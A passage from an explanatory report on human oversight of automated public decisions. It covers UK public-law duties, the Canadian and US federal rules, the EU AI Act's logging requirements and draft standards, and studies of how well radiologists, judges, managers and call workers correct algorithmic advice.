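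An official also may not *fetter* her discretion, which means applying a policy so rigidly that she will not consider an exception. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The government refused it an investment grant because of a policy against funding items under £25. The company lost in the House of Lords, then the highest court. The judges accepted that a department handling many applications may have a policy, even one close to a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

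The threshold in the benefits office resembles the £25 policy. If hardship payments are discretionary, the office may use a score to sort the applications, but an officer must be willing to consider what a claimant tells her about his case. If she refuses everyone above the threshold without reading the files, she does roughly what the housing minister did, except that she hands the decision to software rather than to another minister. An override button would not make her refusals lawful, because their lawfulness depends on whether she was prepared to use it. These rules give less help to a claimant when statute fixes his entitlement, since the officer then has no discretion to surrender or fetter.

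### The duty to inquire

Another rule applies whether or not an official defers to anybody. It comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, which take pupils of all abilities. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils for them before the school year began. The education secretary doubted that the council had time, particularly as teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

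The House of Lords found the order unlawful in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977). According to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026), Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the correct question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. That question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

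The officer has to decide whether the woman with the £900 deposit is entitled to the benefit, not whether her bank statement looks suspicious. An officer who only agrees that the deposit looks like income may have answered the wrong question. An officer who does consider entitlement, but never asks the woman where the money came from, may lack the information to decide it.

Huq argues that this duty extends to the AI system. If AI materially influences a decision, the public authority should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. This matters because the duty still applies when a person's meaningful involvement takes a decision outside the special safeguards of the UK GDPR. The law firm Pinsent Masons observes that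 many AI systems only make recommendations so that decisions fall outside those safeguards.

On this approach, an office that uses the flag only to choose which files to open would need to know relatively little about the system, as long as its officers then decide from the evidence. An office whose officers refuse claims largely because of a flag would need to know much more, including that 30% of the flags are wrong. An officer can't reasonably investigate the training data herself, but the authority is legally responsible, so presumably it could test the system and give all five officers the results.

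The case for examining the system as well as the file is that the system's mistakes repeat. A system that can't recognise a repaid loan may flag everyone who receives one, so its error can affect more people than an officer's misreading of a single statement. Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* identifies several problems with these systems, including the scale of such errors, their opacity and their use of correlation in place of causation. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's article for councils, warns that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where key data came from or how good they were.

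Courts are reluctant to intervene, however. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that the authority itself decides what inquiries to make. A claimant has to show that no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely that further inquiries would have been sensible. But the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Balajigari* (2019), which concerned migrants accused of misreporting their earnings, that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

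Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts this standard is strict enough for AI. Craig thinks the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts review such decisions more closely where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq would keep the existing standard, because information about a system can become so central to a decision that acting without it is irrational.

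Suppose the office had read the supplier's accuracy report but had never tested the system on its own claims. Under the existing standard, a judge might treat a local test as desirable but not essential, in which case the claimant would lose. A judge following Craig's approach could ask the office to justify not running one. Huq's version fits more easily with earlier cases, but it would probably protect claimants mainly from authorities that made no serious inquiries.

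Claimants could also argue that an authority should have collected statistics on its own decisions. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether the courts can require public bodies to gather this kind of systemic information, and considers the *Tameside* duty as one route. If the argument succeeded, an office that never counted its wrong refusals might have failed to inform itself properly.

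None of this requires officials to distrust AI. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, has pointed out that an algorithm can often find patterns people overlook, and has cited research in which doctors assessed heart scans more accurately with AI. An authority that has tested its system and found it reliable has good reason to give weight to the system's output.

### Canada's Directive and the American memorandum

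English courts usually examine these questions after someone complains, whereas Canada's federal government asks departments to consider them in advance. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects could be. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision.

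The questionnaire comes close to the banks' approach in asking whether staff can override the system and whether the department will log the overrides. Good answers earn mitigation points. In the version in use in 2025, a department that earned at least 80% of the available points could deduct 15% from its impact score. A benefits system with a score of 55% would start at Level III (51% to 75%). The deduction would lower its score to about 47%, or Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. An override log could therefore help a department qualify to automate decisions that its staff would otherwise have made, sometimes by overriding the system.

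In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It classes a system as *high-impact AI* if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it afterwards and offer people a way to appeal. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid these requirements by adding a reviewer.

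OMB also requires human oversight and accountability suited to the use, and adequate training and assessment for the people who operate the system. Agencies can choose the form of assessment, so one could test its officers on old files with known answers, while another could have them complete an online course. Officials can waive individual requirements if they document their reasons. Canada's Directive is clearer about when a person must decide, but under both sets of rules an agency can comply without finding out how often its reviewers are right.

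### What AI frameworks could borrow

The benefits office could easily adopt the banks' paperwork. It could give each override a specific reason code. When officers start clearing a whole group of flags, such as those caused by repaid loans, it could require a manager's approval and set a date to reconsider the practice.

The comparison with outcomes transfers less well from banking to benefits decisions. A bank can wait to see whether a borrower repays, but what a claimant does after her payment stops doesn't show whether she was entitled to it. She may appeal, but she may also give up or never learn that the decision was wrong. Most cases do have a right answer, but the office has to spend staff time reopening files to find it.

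Some public decisions have no right answer that anyone could discover. If an officer refuses a discretionary hardship payment, a later investigation can establish how much money the applicant had, but not whether the officer should have helped. In asylum cases, officials also rarely learn what would have happened to someone they refused. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) considers how public law, data protection, equality and human rights law apply to two AI tools used by British asylum staff, one of which summarises interviews. If a summary left out a threat that the applicant had described, the official might not know, and later events would be unlikely to reveal the omission.

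Banks also make judgements that they can't check against data, at least for some years, and the PRA has a procedure in which an independent reviewer examines the reasoning behind an adjustment and whether the assumptions make sense. An office could do the same for hardship decisions. A second officer would assess a sample of files without seeing the first officer's answers, and the two would then compare their reasons. Agreement wouldn't prove them right, since they might share a prejudice. But if one officer helped 40 of 100 applicants and the other only 10 of the same 100, the office would know that the result depended heavily on which officer decided the case.

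Public law limits how far the office could follow the banks in trying to make overrides unnecessary. If officers excuse late forms from hospital patients every month, the office can turn the exception into a rule, and claimants will get more consistent treatment. But under *British Oxygen*, an officer with discretion must still listen to a claimant whose circumstances nobody anticipated, even if the model has worked perfectly for years.

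A bank also pays for many of its own mistakes, because a bad loan reduces its profit. When the benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant bears most of the cost and the office spends less. Its managers therefore have less reason to look for wrong refusals than a bank's managers have to look for bad loans, so voluntary guidance modelled on the banks' would probably achieve less there.

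## What system logs record about the people involved

To find its wrong refusals, a benefits office would need records of how its officers reached them. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically in logs, but its logging rules mainly concern the software. For most of these systems, the rules do not expressly require logs to include anything about the person who reviewed an output.

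### What Article 12 requires

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official online text, requires the log to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially;
- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it;
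- helping the deployer monitor how the system operates.

The provider has to work out which events are relevant. The company that sells the flagging system could reasonably include overrides, since 300 cleared flags out of 1,000 would suggest the system makes many mistakes. But it could also argue that logging error messages, accuracy figures and the number of flags is enough.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a stadium camera system used to find banned fans. Those logs must show when each use of the system began and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match and who verified the result. The last item relates to the rule that two people must confirm a match, but the log need not show how long they looked at the images or why they agreed.

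The July 2026 amendments did not change this. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, revises Article 11 and then Article 17, and nothing in between. *Article 12*, a page by the compliance company Holistic AI, confirms that the consolidated text of Article 12 has not changed since lawmakers adopted it. The amendments let the Commission limit the logging rules for AI in products such as medical devices if other EU safety law gives equivalent protection, but this doesn't affect benefits systems.

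Article 12 of the Act doesn't expressly require logs to identify the operator, except for some biometric systems. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which proposes an AI tool for finding gaps in compliance, lists an operator ID as a mandatory log field without limiting it to biometric systems. An office that followed this advice would know which officer handled each flag.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial-services law requires. A provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

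Suppose the system flags a claim in March 2028, an officer refuses it, and the claimant goes to court in November. The company must still have its design documents for the override button, but the office may have deleted the log of the flag in September. The claimant could argue that six months was too short for a system whose results people can challenge for longer than that.

The retention duties in Articles 19 and 26(6) apply only to logs that the AI system generates automatically. If officers enter their decisions in a separate case-management program that receives the system's flags, those decisions are probably not part of the AI system's log. A reason that an officer types in may not be part of it either. Public-records laws may still require the office to keep this information.

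### The draft logging standards

The harmonised standard for Article 12, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, is still a draft. It went out for public enquiry in May 2026 and is planned for publication in May 2027. The distributor iTeh Standards sells the full text but offers the definitions, the first part of the chapter on record-keeping and the titles of the remaining clauses for free.

The draft defines an *event* as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. This is broad enough to cover an officer clearing a flag. It could also cover an officer confirming a flag without opening the bank statement, if the provider expected her to open it. But the draft's examples are changes in sensor readings, computing resources, accuracy, security and data quality, and none is a person's decision.

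*Traceability* in Article 12 means being able to reconstruct from the automatic logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The system was working as designed when it flagged the woman who had received £900 from her sister. An authority could confirm this from the logs and still find no indication of why an officer stopped or continued her payments.

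A provider must also decide how much traceability its system needs, based on the harm the system could cause. If that harm is irreversible, the provider must make sure the logs last long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. Where a wrong refusal could cause a claimant to lose her home, for example, this could mean keeping logs for longer than the six-month minimum.

The remaining clauses are available only in the paid text, but their titles show that the draft groups the events to log under hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and support for deployers. The clause on deployers could well require a log of overrides, but the only title that mentions reviewers is "Natural persons involved in review" (clause 5.6.5), in the section on remote biometric identification. The titles in that section follow the minimum list in Article 12.

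The European draft relies on an international one, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, which covers people in more detail. The November 2025 version gives a "user override event" as an example of something to log and mentions that users can create entries by hand. It also recognises screenshots as log entries, which would let an office preserve what an officer saw. These are examples of what a log can contain, and providers must choose which events to log according to risk. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft, so some of this wording may have changed.

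VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes some of the clauses that iTeh Standards does not provide for free. According to VDE, interventions by users or operators are one of three triggers for logging, and the log should include user IDs "where privacy permits". The draft defines an AI user as an organisation or entity, so a user ID might identify the benefits office rather than the individual officer.

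An override is clearly an intervention, but confirming a flag may not be. A provider could therefore log every override in detail and record nothing when an officer agrees with the system. The office would then have the least information about the flags that officers wrongly confirmed.

### Two records of the same claim

Article 12 does not prescribe a format, but a log entry for the woman with the £900 deposit might look like this:

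- Time: 14 March 2028, 09:12:07
- System version: 3.2
- Input: claim 48213, with bank data to 10 March
- Score: 0.81 (threshold 0.70)
- Output: flag for review

This entry would help an authority check that the company's approved software produced the flag, but it would be the same whether the claim then went to a careful officer or to the one who confirms every flag in ten seconds. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues similarly that, for AI agents, a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but fail as evidence that effective oversight was possible.

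To reconstruct the careful officer's judgement, the office would need something closer to this:

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewer and authority | Officer 3, who may clear a flag without approval |
| On screen | The flag, the score of 0.81 and the words "undeclared deposit", all visible before she opened the file |
| Time available | Four files due that week |
| Time taken | Opened at 10:04, decided at 10:31 |
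| Other evidence | Bank statements from January to March; phone call to the claimant |
| Decision | Override because the flag was wrong; payments continue |
| Reason | The claimant lent her sister £900 in January, and the March deposit was the repayment |
| Reason entered | 10:30, before the decision took effect |

Software can record the screen, the times and the documents the reviewer opened, but someone has to set this up in advance. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026) started a discussion on a European Commission forum about how organisations could prove what a reviewer saw six months earlier. Royce Priem replied that some facts, such as what was on the screen and whether the reviewer could still intervene, exist only at the time of the decision. If the company redesigns its screen in June, the office can't reliably recover what the reviewer saw in March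 unless it saved a copy or the software can recreate the old version.

The officer's authority would come from the office's own rules. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that deployers often rely on an organisation chart to prove oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what she may decide, what should make her intervene and where she can escalate a case.

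Only the officer can give her reason for a decision, and the office's form can affect how she decides. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's article on an EDPS checklist, notes that reviewers may have to justify disagreeing with a system more fully than agreeing with it. If the benefits office required a reason only for overrides, an officer could save the three minutes it might take to write one by confirming the flag. Requiring a reason for every decision would remove that incentive. Writing the reasons for 1,000 flags a year would take about 50 hours, compared with 500 hours for the reviews themselves.

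The office may not be able to add these fields to software it has bought. DLA Piper therefore suggests that buyers ask what the logs will contain, whether the logs are enough to reconstruct a decision, and whether the software stores overrides with the reasons for them. A buyer has the most leverage over these features before it signs the contract.

### Can a record show judgement?

Even the longer record can't show what an officer was thinking. She might write "checked bank statement" without having looked at it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) illustrates how little an automatic check can detect. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records, each version with a single defect. A standard format check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the fields for the rule and the limits of the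 decision were present but empty. The experiment covers only one format, which Brandes designed, but no format check could establish whether a plausible entry was true.

A record can contain statements that other people can check. If an officer rejects a flag on a claim and writes that the claimant lent her sister £900 in January, a colleague can look for the payment in the January bank statement. If the officer writes only "flag incorrect", the colleague has to investigate the whole claim again. Logged times can expose rushed reviews, but a long time doesn't prove a careful one, because an officer may leave a file open for 27 minutes while at lunch. Auditors can compare these records with a fresh review of the same files.

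An office could also leave damaging entries out of its records. Brandes cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that a record written only by the organisation under audit cannot prove that nothing is missing. A copy held by the software company would make later deletions easier to detect, though it would not reveal a phone call that nobody had logged.

Another difficulty is that people can write their reasons after the decision. When a claimant appeals, an office might find a better justification than the one its officer had at the time. American courts try to prevent this when they review government decisions. Brandes describes a 2020 Supreme Court ruling under which an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not supply new ones.

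An office could apply the same rule to its records. The officer would have to enter her reason before the payment stopped, and the software would lock the entry and store any later explanation separately. This would prevent the office from replacing the reason after an appeal. But an officer could still accept the flag first and think of a reason two minutes later.

Organisations can also make mandatory reasons nearly useless by writing them in stock phrases. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why they restrict users' content, and Brandes examined 25 of these explanations, each from a different platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule the platform applied. The sample was small, and Brandes used a language model to code the explanations, then checked its coding. But the result suggests that the benefits office would need someone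 to read the officers' reasons and return any that explain nothing.

Brandes reports that Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most respondents who had seen record-keeping change their organisation described the change as positive, but some described colleagues who altered the timing or content of records, or falsified them. This is a reason to have the software record times and documents automatically. The officer's own account is also more useful if someone can compare it with those entries.

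### Logging as surveillance of staff

A log detailed enough to identify the officer who spends ten seconds on each flag would also show how fast her four colleagues work and how often each disagrees with the system. A manager who wanted quicker decisions could use it against the most careful officer. In Poland's employment services, some local managers discouraged overrides, and a log with names would have shown them which staff to pressure. Officers who expect this may confirm more flags to protect themselves, so logging could make their judgement worse.

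Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, want organisations to record human decisions as well as technical events, from commissioning a system to investigating its mistakes. But they warn that recording everything creates a risk of surveillance and can make useful information harder to find. They argue that records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. For the benefits office, this could mean recording the documents an officer relied on but not every keystroke. The office could also replace names with codes and let only an independent reviewer match the two, so that an officer who never reads the files could still be identified and retrained.

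The AI Act gives officers limited protection. According to the European Commission, Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before making them "subject to the use" of a high-risk system. This requirement arguably does not cover officers who use a system to assess other people. In the Commission's forum, Remy Wehrung predicted that organisations would use AI agents to check whether human oversight met the legal conditions. An agent that evaluated the officers' performance could be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers. The officers would then be subject to its use, and their employer would have to inform them.

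Officers may also benefit from a fuller record. Cobbe, Lee and Singh point out that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies. An officer looks careless if the log shows only that she took two minutes to confirm a wrong flag, but if it also shows that her manager had given her 200 files to finish that day, an investigator has a reason to question the manager.

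## Experiments on how well people correct automated outputs

A log may show that an officer spent 27 minutes on a flag and wrote down a reason, but not whether her decision was right. Researchers can test this by giving people wrong advice in cases with known answers, or by tracking the outcomes of real decisions. Results vary widely. Radiologists in one experiment misread most of the scans for which a system gave wrong advice, while child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania often noticed when a risk score was wrong.

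### Three ways to misuse advice

*Automation bias* leads to two kinds of mistake. An officer makes a *commission error* if she acts on a wrong flag, for example by stopping payments to the woman whose sister had repaid a loan. She makes an *omission error* if she overlooks a suspicious claim because the system didn't flag it. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, where pilots relied on automated signals instead of looking for information themselves.

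*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to disregard an algorithm after seeing that it can be wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova review the earlier research in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. People relied less on an algorithm after watching it repeat a mistake, and some knowingly accepted less accurate results in return for a little control over them. Studies have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where there is a correct answer to find, and aversion mostly in forecasting, where even the best prediction is often wrong.

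*Selective adherence* means following advice when it fits one's prejudices. An officer might confirm every flag on a foreign claimant but carefully check flags on everyone else, and her overall override rate could still look normal.

To detect automation bias, researchers give people wrong advice and compare their accuracy with that of people who received correct advice or none. To detect aversion, they count how often people reject correct advice. For selective adherence, they also need to know what the reviewer prefers, or how she treats different groups when the advice is the same. The override rate alone can't distinguish these three tendencies. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the system in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the officers deferred too readily or the system was usually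 right.

### Wrong advice about medical scans

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the best-known recent experiment on automation bias, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each scan. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

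Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct, and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These drops combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, because the comparison is not with unaided reading. The experimenters invented the AI product and made it wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The results show that even experts can be misled, but they don't measure how often this happens in a hospital.

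In a smaller experiment on brain scans, greater experience gave readers more protection against the AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 when using the AI. Among very experienced readers, the number was 19 both with and without the AI.

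Omission errors can be just as serious. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures are also weak evidence about ordinary practice.

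Another experiment suggests that the problem isn't specific to machines. Physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A colleague's opinion could mislead an officer at the benefits office in much the same way as the system's output if she sees it before forming her own.

AI advice can still improve doctors' overall results. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard mammogram reading or reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors using AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without AI. Both trials measured how well people and AI performed together, so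 a very good system could produce these gains even if doctors rarely corrected it.

### Advice from language models

Checking a flagged spot on a scan may take only a second look, but checking a complete diagnosis written in confident prose by a language model may take as much thought as reaching one independently. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. On this reasoning, an officer could check "undeclared deposit on 10 March" more easily than a paragraph about a claimant's suspicious spending habits.

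An early trial randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional resources, either alone or with GPT-4, a model from 2023. They worked through written cases, and experts scored their reasoning. According to Sánchez, physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The physicians evidently didn't benefit from using a model that outscored them, but the trial didn't establish whether they distrusted it, asked it the wrong questions or stuck to their first impressions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later randomised trial of GPT-4 in patient-care tasks found a modest improvement.

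Training doesn't reliably prevent people from following incorrect outputs. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy received suggestions from a language model. For half of them, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

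Showing people a model's reasoning may not help them correct its errors either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians attempted a diagnosis, saw a model's answer and tried again. When the answer was misleading, their second attempt often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's step-by-step reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce the effect. The estimates are too imprecise to show the size of the effect. The physicians tended to rate the misleading answers as neutral or poor, so some may have sensed a problem without being able to correct the diagnosis.

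These results don't yield a single figure for automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that its size and persistence appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions.

Someone supervising an *AI agent*, which carries out a series of actions such as editing files or sending messages, has to decide which actions to approve and when to interrupt, rather than judge a single recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer, as well as research on how developers oversee software agents. Experiments on single recommendations may poorly predict how well people supervise agents, because the effects of a wrongly approved action may not be visible until several steps later.

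### Reviewers and discrimination

Medical experiments usually test whether people notice factual errors. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, examined whether reviewers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other data, while the "fair" models left those two out.

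Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. Those with AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic that went into it. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, so they had a reason to take good advice.

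Most participants made little use of the AI. Even when its output clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Participants also followed the fair and generic models equally often, despite the warning.

Participants disregarded much of the advice, but it still changed whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared with the fair models, and with the generic models they favoured men. The generic models also shifted choices against Italians, so participants did not filter out the discriminatory part of the advice.

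The evidence on selective adherence is weaker. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic models more often when the models' recommendations matched their own preferences. But someone who ignored the AI would also appear to follow it more often when its advice matched what they already preferred. A better test is whether AI advice made participants' preferences affect their choices more. The researchers found that it didn't, although participants' prejudice persisted.

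The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Adding numbers for five minutes is a crude substitute for doing a job, so the effects may differ in size in real hiring. The JRC's summary, by EU Policy Lab (2025), nevertheless concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

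### Judges and managers who overrode the system

Field studies use real decisions instead of artificial tasks, but researchers then have to work out which decisions were right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges in a large eastern US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Across 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

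By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. A judge who releases few people will see little misconduct however poor her judgement, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

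Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of those released commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. The algorithm would have released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. If 12 of them would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate would be 15%, and the judge's overrides would have raised the misconduct rate by 5 percentage points.

Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. However, the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used this to measure how misconduct changed as judges released a larger share of defendants below a given score, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released all of them. This gave an estimate of misconduct under the algorithm at every release rate, though its accuracy depends on whether they extended the trend correctly.

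On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar across kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants. Although the judges averaged about 600 cases each, most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to identify reliably which judges beat the algorithm.

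Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges received an explicit algorithmic recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes how risky a decision is for the judge, who may, for example, feel safer releasing someone if she can point to official advice.

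*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar pattern among managers at 15 firms that hired for routine service jobs. A test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. An exception was a case where a manager hired, say, a yellow applicant while passing over a green one. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. The median worker stayed 99 days, so the difference was roughly a week.

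The data do not show whether a green applicant had turned down an offer, so some of those managers may have been hiring their second choice. The researchers got similar results when they looked only at vacancies with enough green applicants to fill every place. They also found no evidence that managers had accepted shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. These results are averages, so some individual exceptions may have been excellent.

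### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study how call workers responded to incorrect risk scores. The tool, introduced in August 2016, gives each report a score from 1 to 20, but it sometimes used incorrect data, such as a zero where a family had a record. The researchers recalculated the correct scores. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding cases in which the workers had no choice.

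When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of reports for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. They were apparently noticing risks that the displayed score did not reflect. The investigations support this, because social workers decided that more than half of the families with understated scores needed services, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

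Workers were less successful at correcting for overstated scores, except at the top of the scale. When a report was marked as needing a supervisor's approval to close, they sent it for investigation 66% of the time overall, and 57% of the time when the fault had wrongly marked it. Some of the wrongly marked reports may have warranted investigation for other reasons.

The fault was usually mild, and even a correct score is only a prediction, so the workers were not necessarily right when they departed from the displayed score. But they were experienced staff making real decisions about children, and they used the tool without following it blindly. The share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45% after the tool's introduction, while their choices became more closely aligned with risk.

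### What separated good overriders from bad

The call workers had heard the phone call and could look up the family's correct records in the county database, and the fault had affected neither source. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had only the scan to check the suggested rating against. An officer who can telephone a claimant is in a better position to correct an automated output than one who sees only the system's summary.

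But extra information doesn't help everyone. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for outwardly similar defendants, but they differed in how they used *private information*, meaning facts available to the judge that the algorithm did not use. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and they detained more low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

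Experience did not always help. Wrong advice had less effect on more experienced radiologists, but the better judges had served no longer than the worse ones. Far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement, however. Experience of doing the task without AI may matter more. Allegheny's workers had learned to assess calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well. There is some evidence that such skills fade. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced Polish endoscopists. In colonoscopies performed without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so changes in the patients could also explain the decline.

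The evidence on how time affects people's ability to correct automated outputs is mostly indirect. Earlier experiments linked time pressure to greater reliance on automated advice, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think that having time to inspect the records helped the call workers. The judges usually decided before their hearings, which generally lasted less than five minutes. But the best judges worked under the same conditions, so more time for everyone might have raised average performance without closing the gap between judges.

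These studies didn't test feedback, which is a plausible remedy, though it can't cover the people whom a manager rejected or a judge detained. Hoffman and colleagues suggest telling managers how their hires turned out or linking the managers' pay to the results. The EDPS cites research in which people who encountered system failures during training later showed less automation bias.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. They also liked and trusted this design less, so an office might have to persuade its staff to use it.

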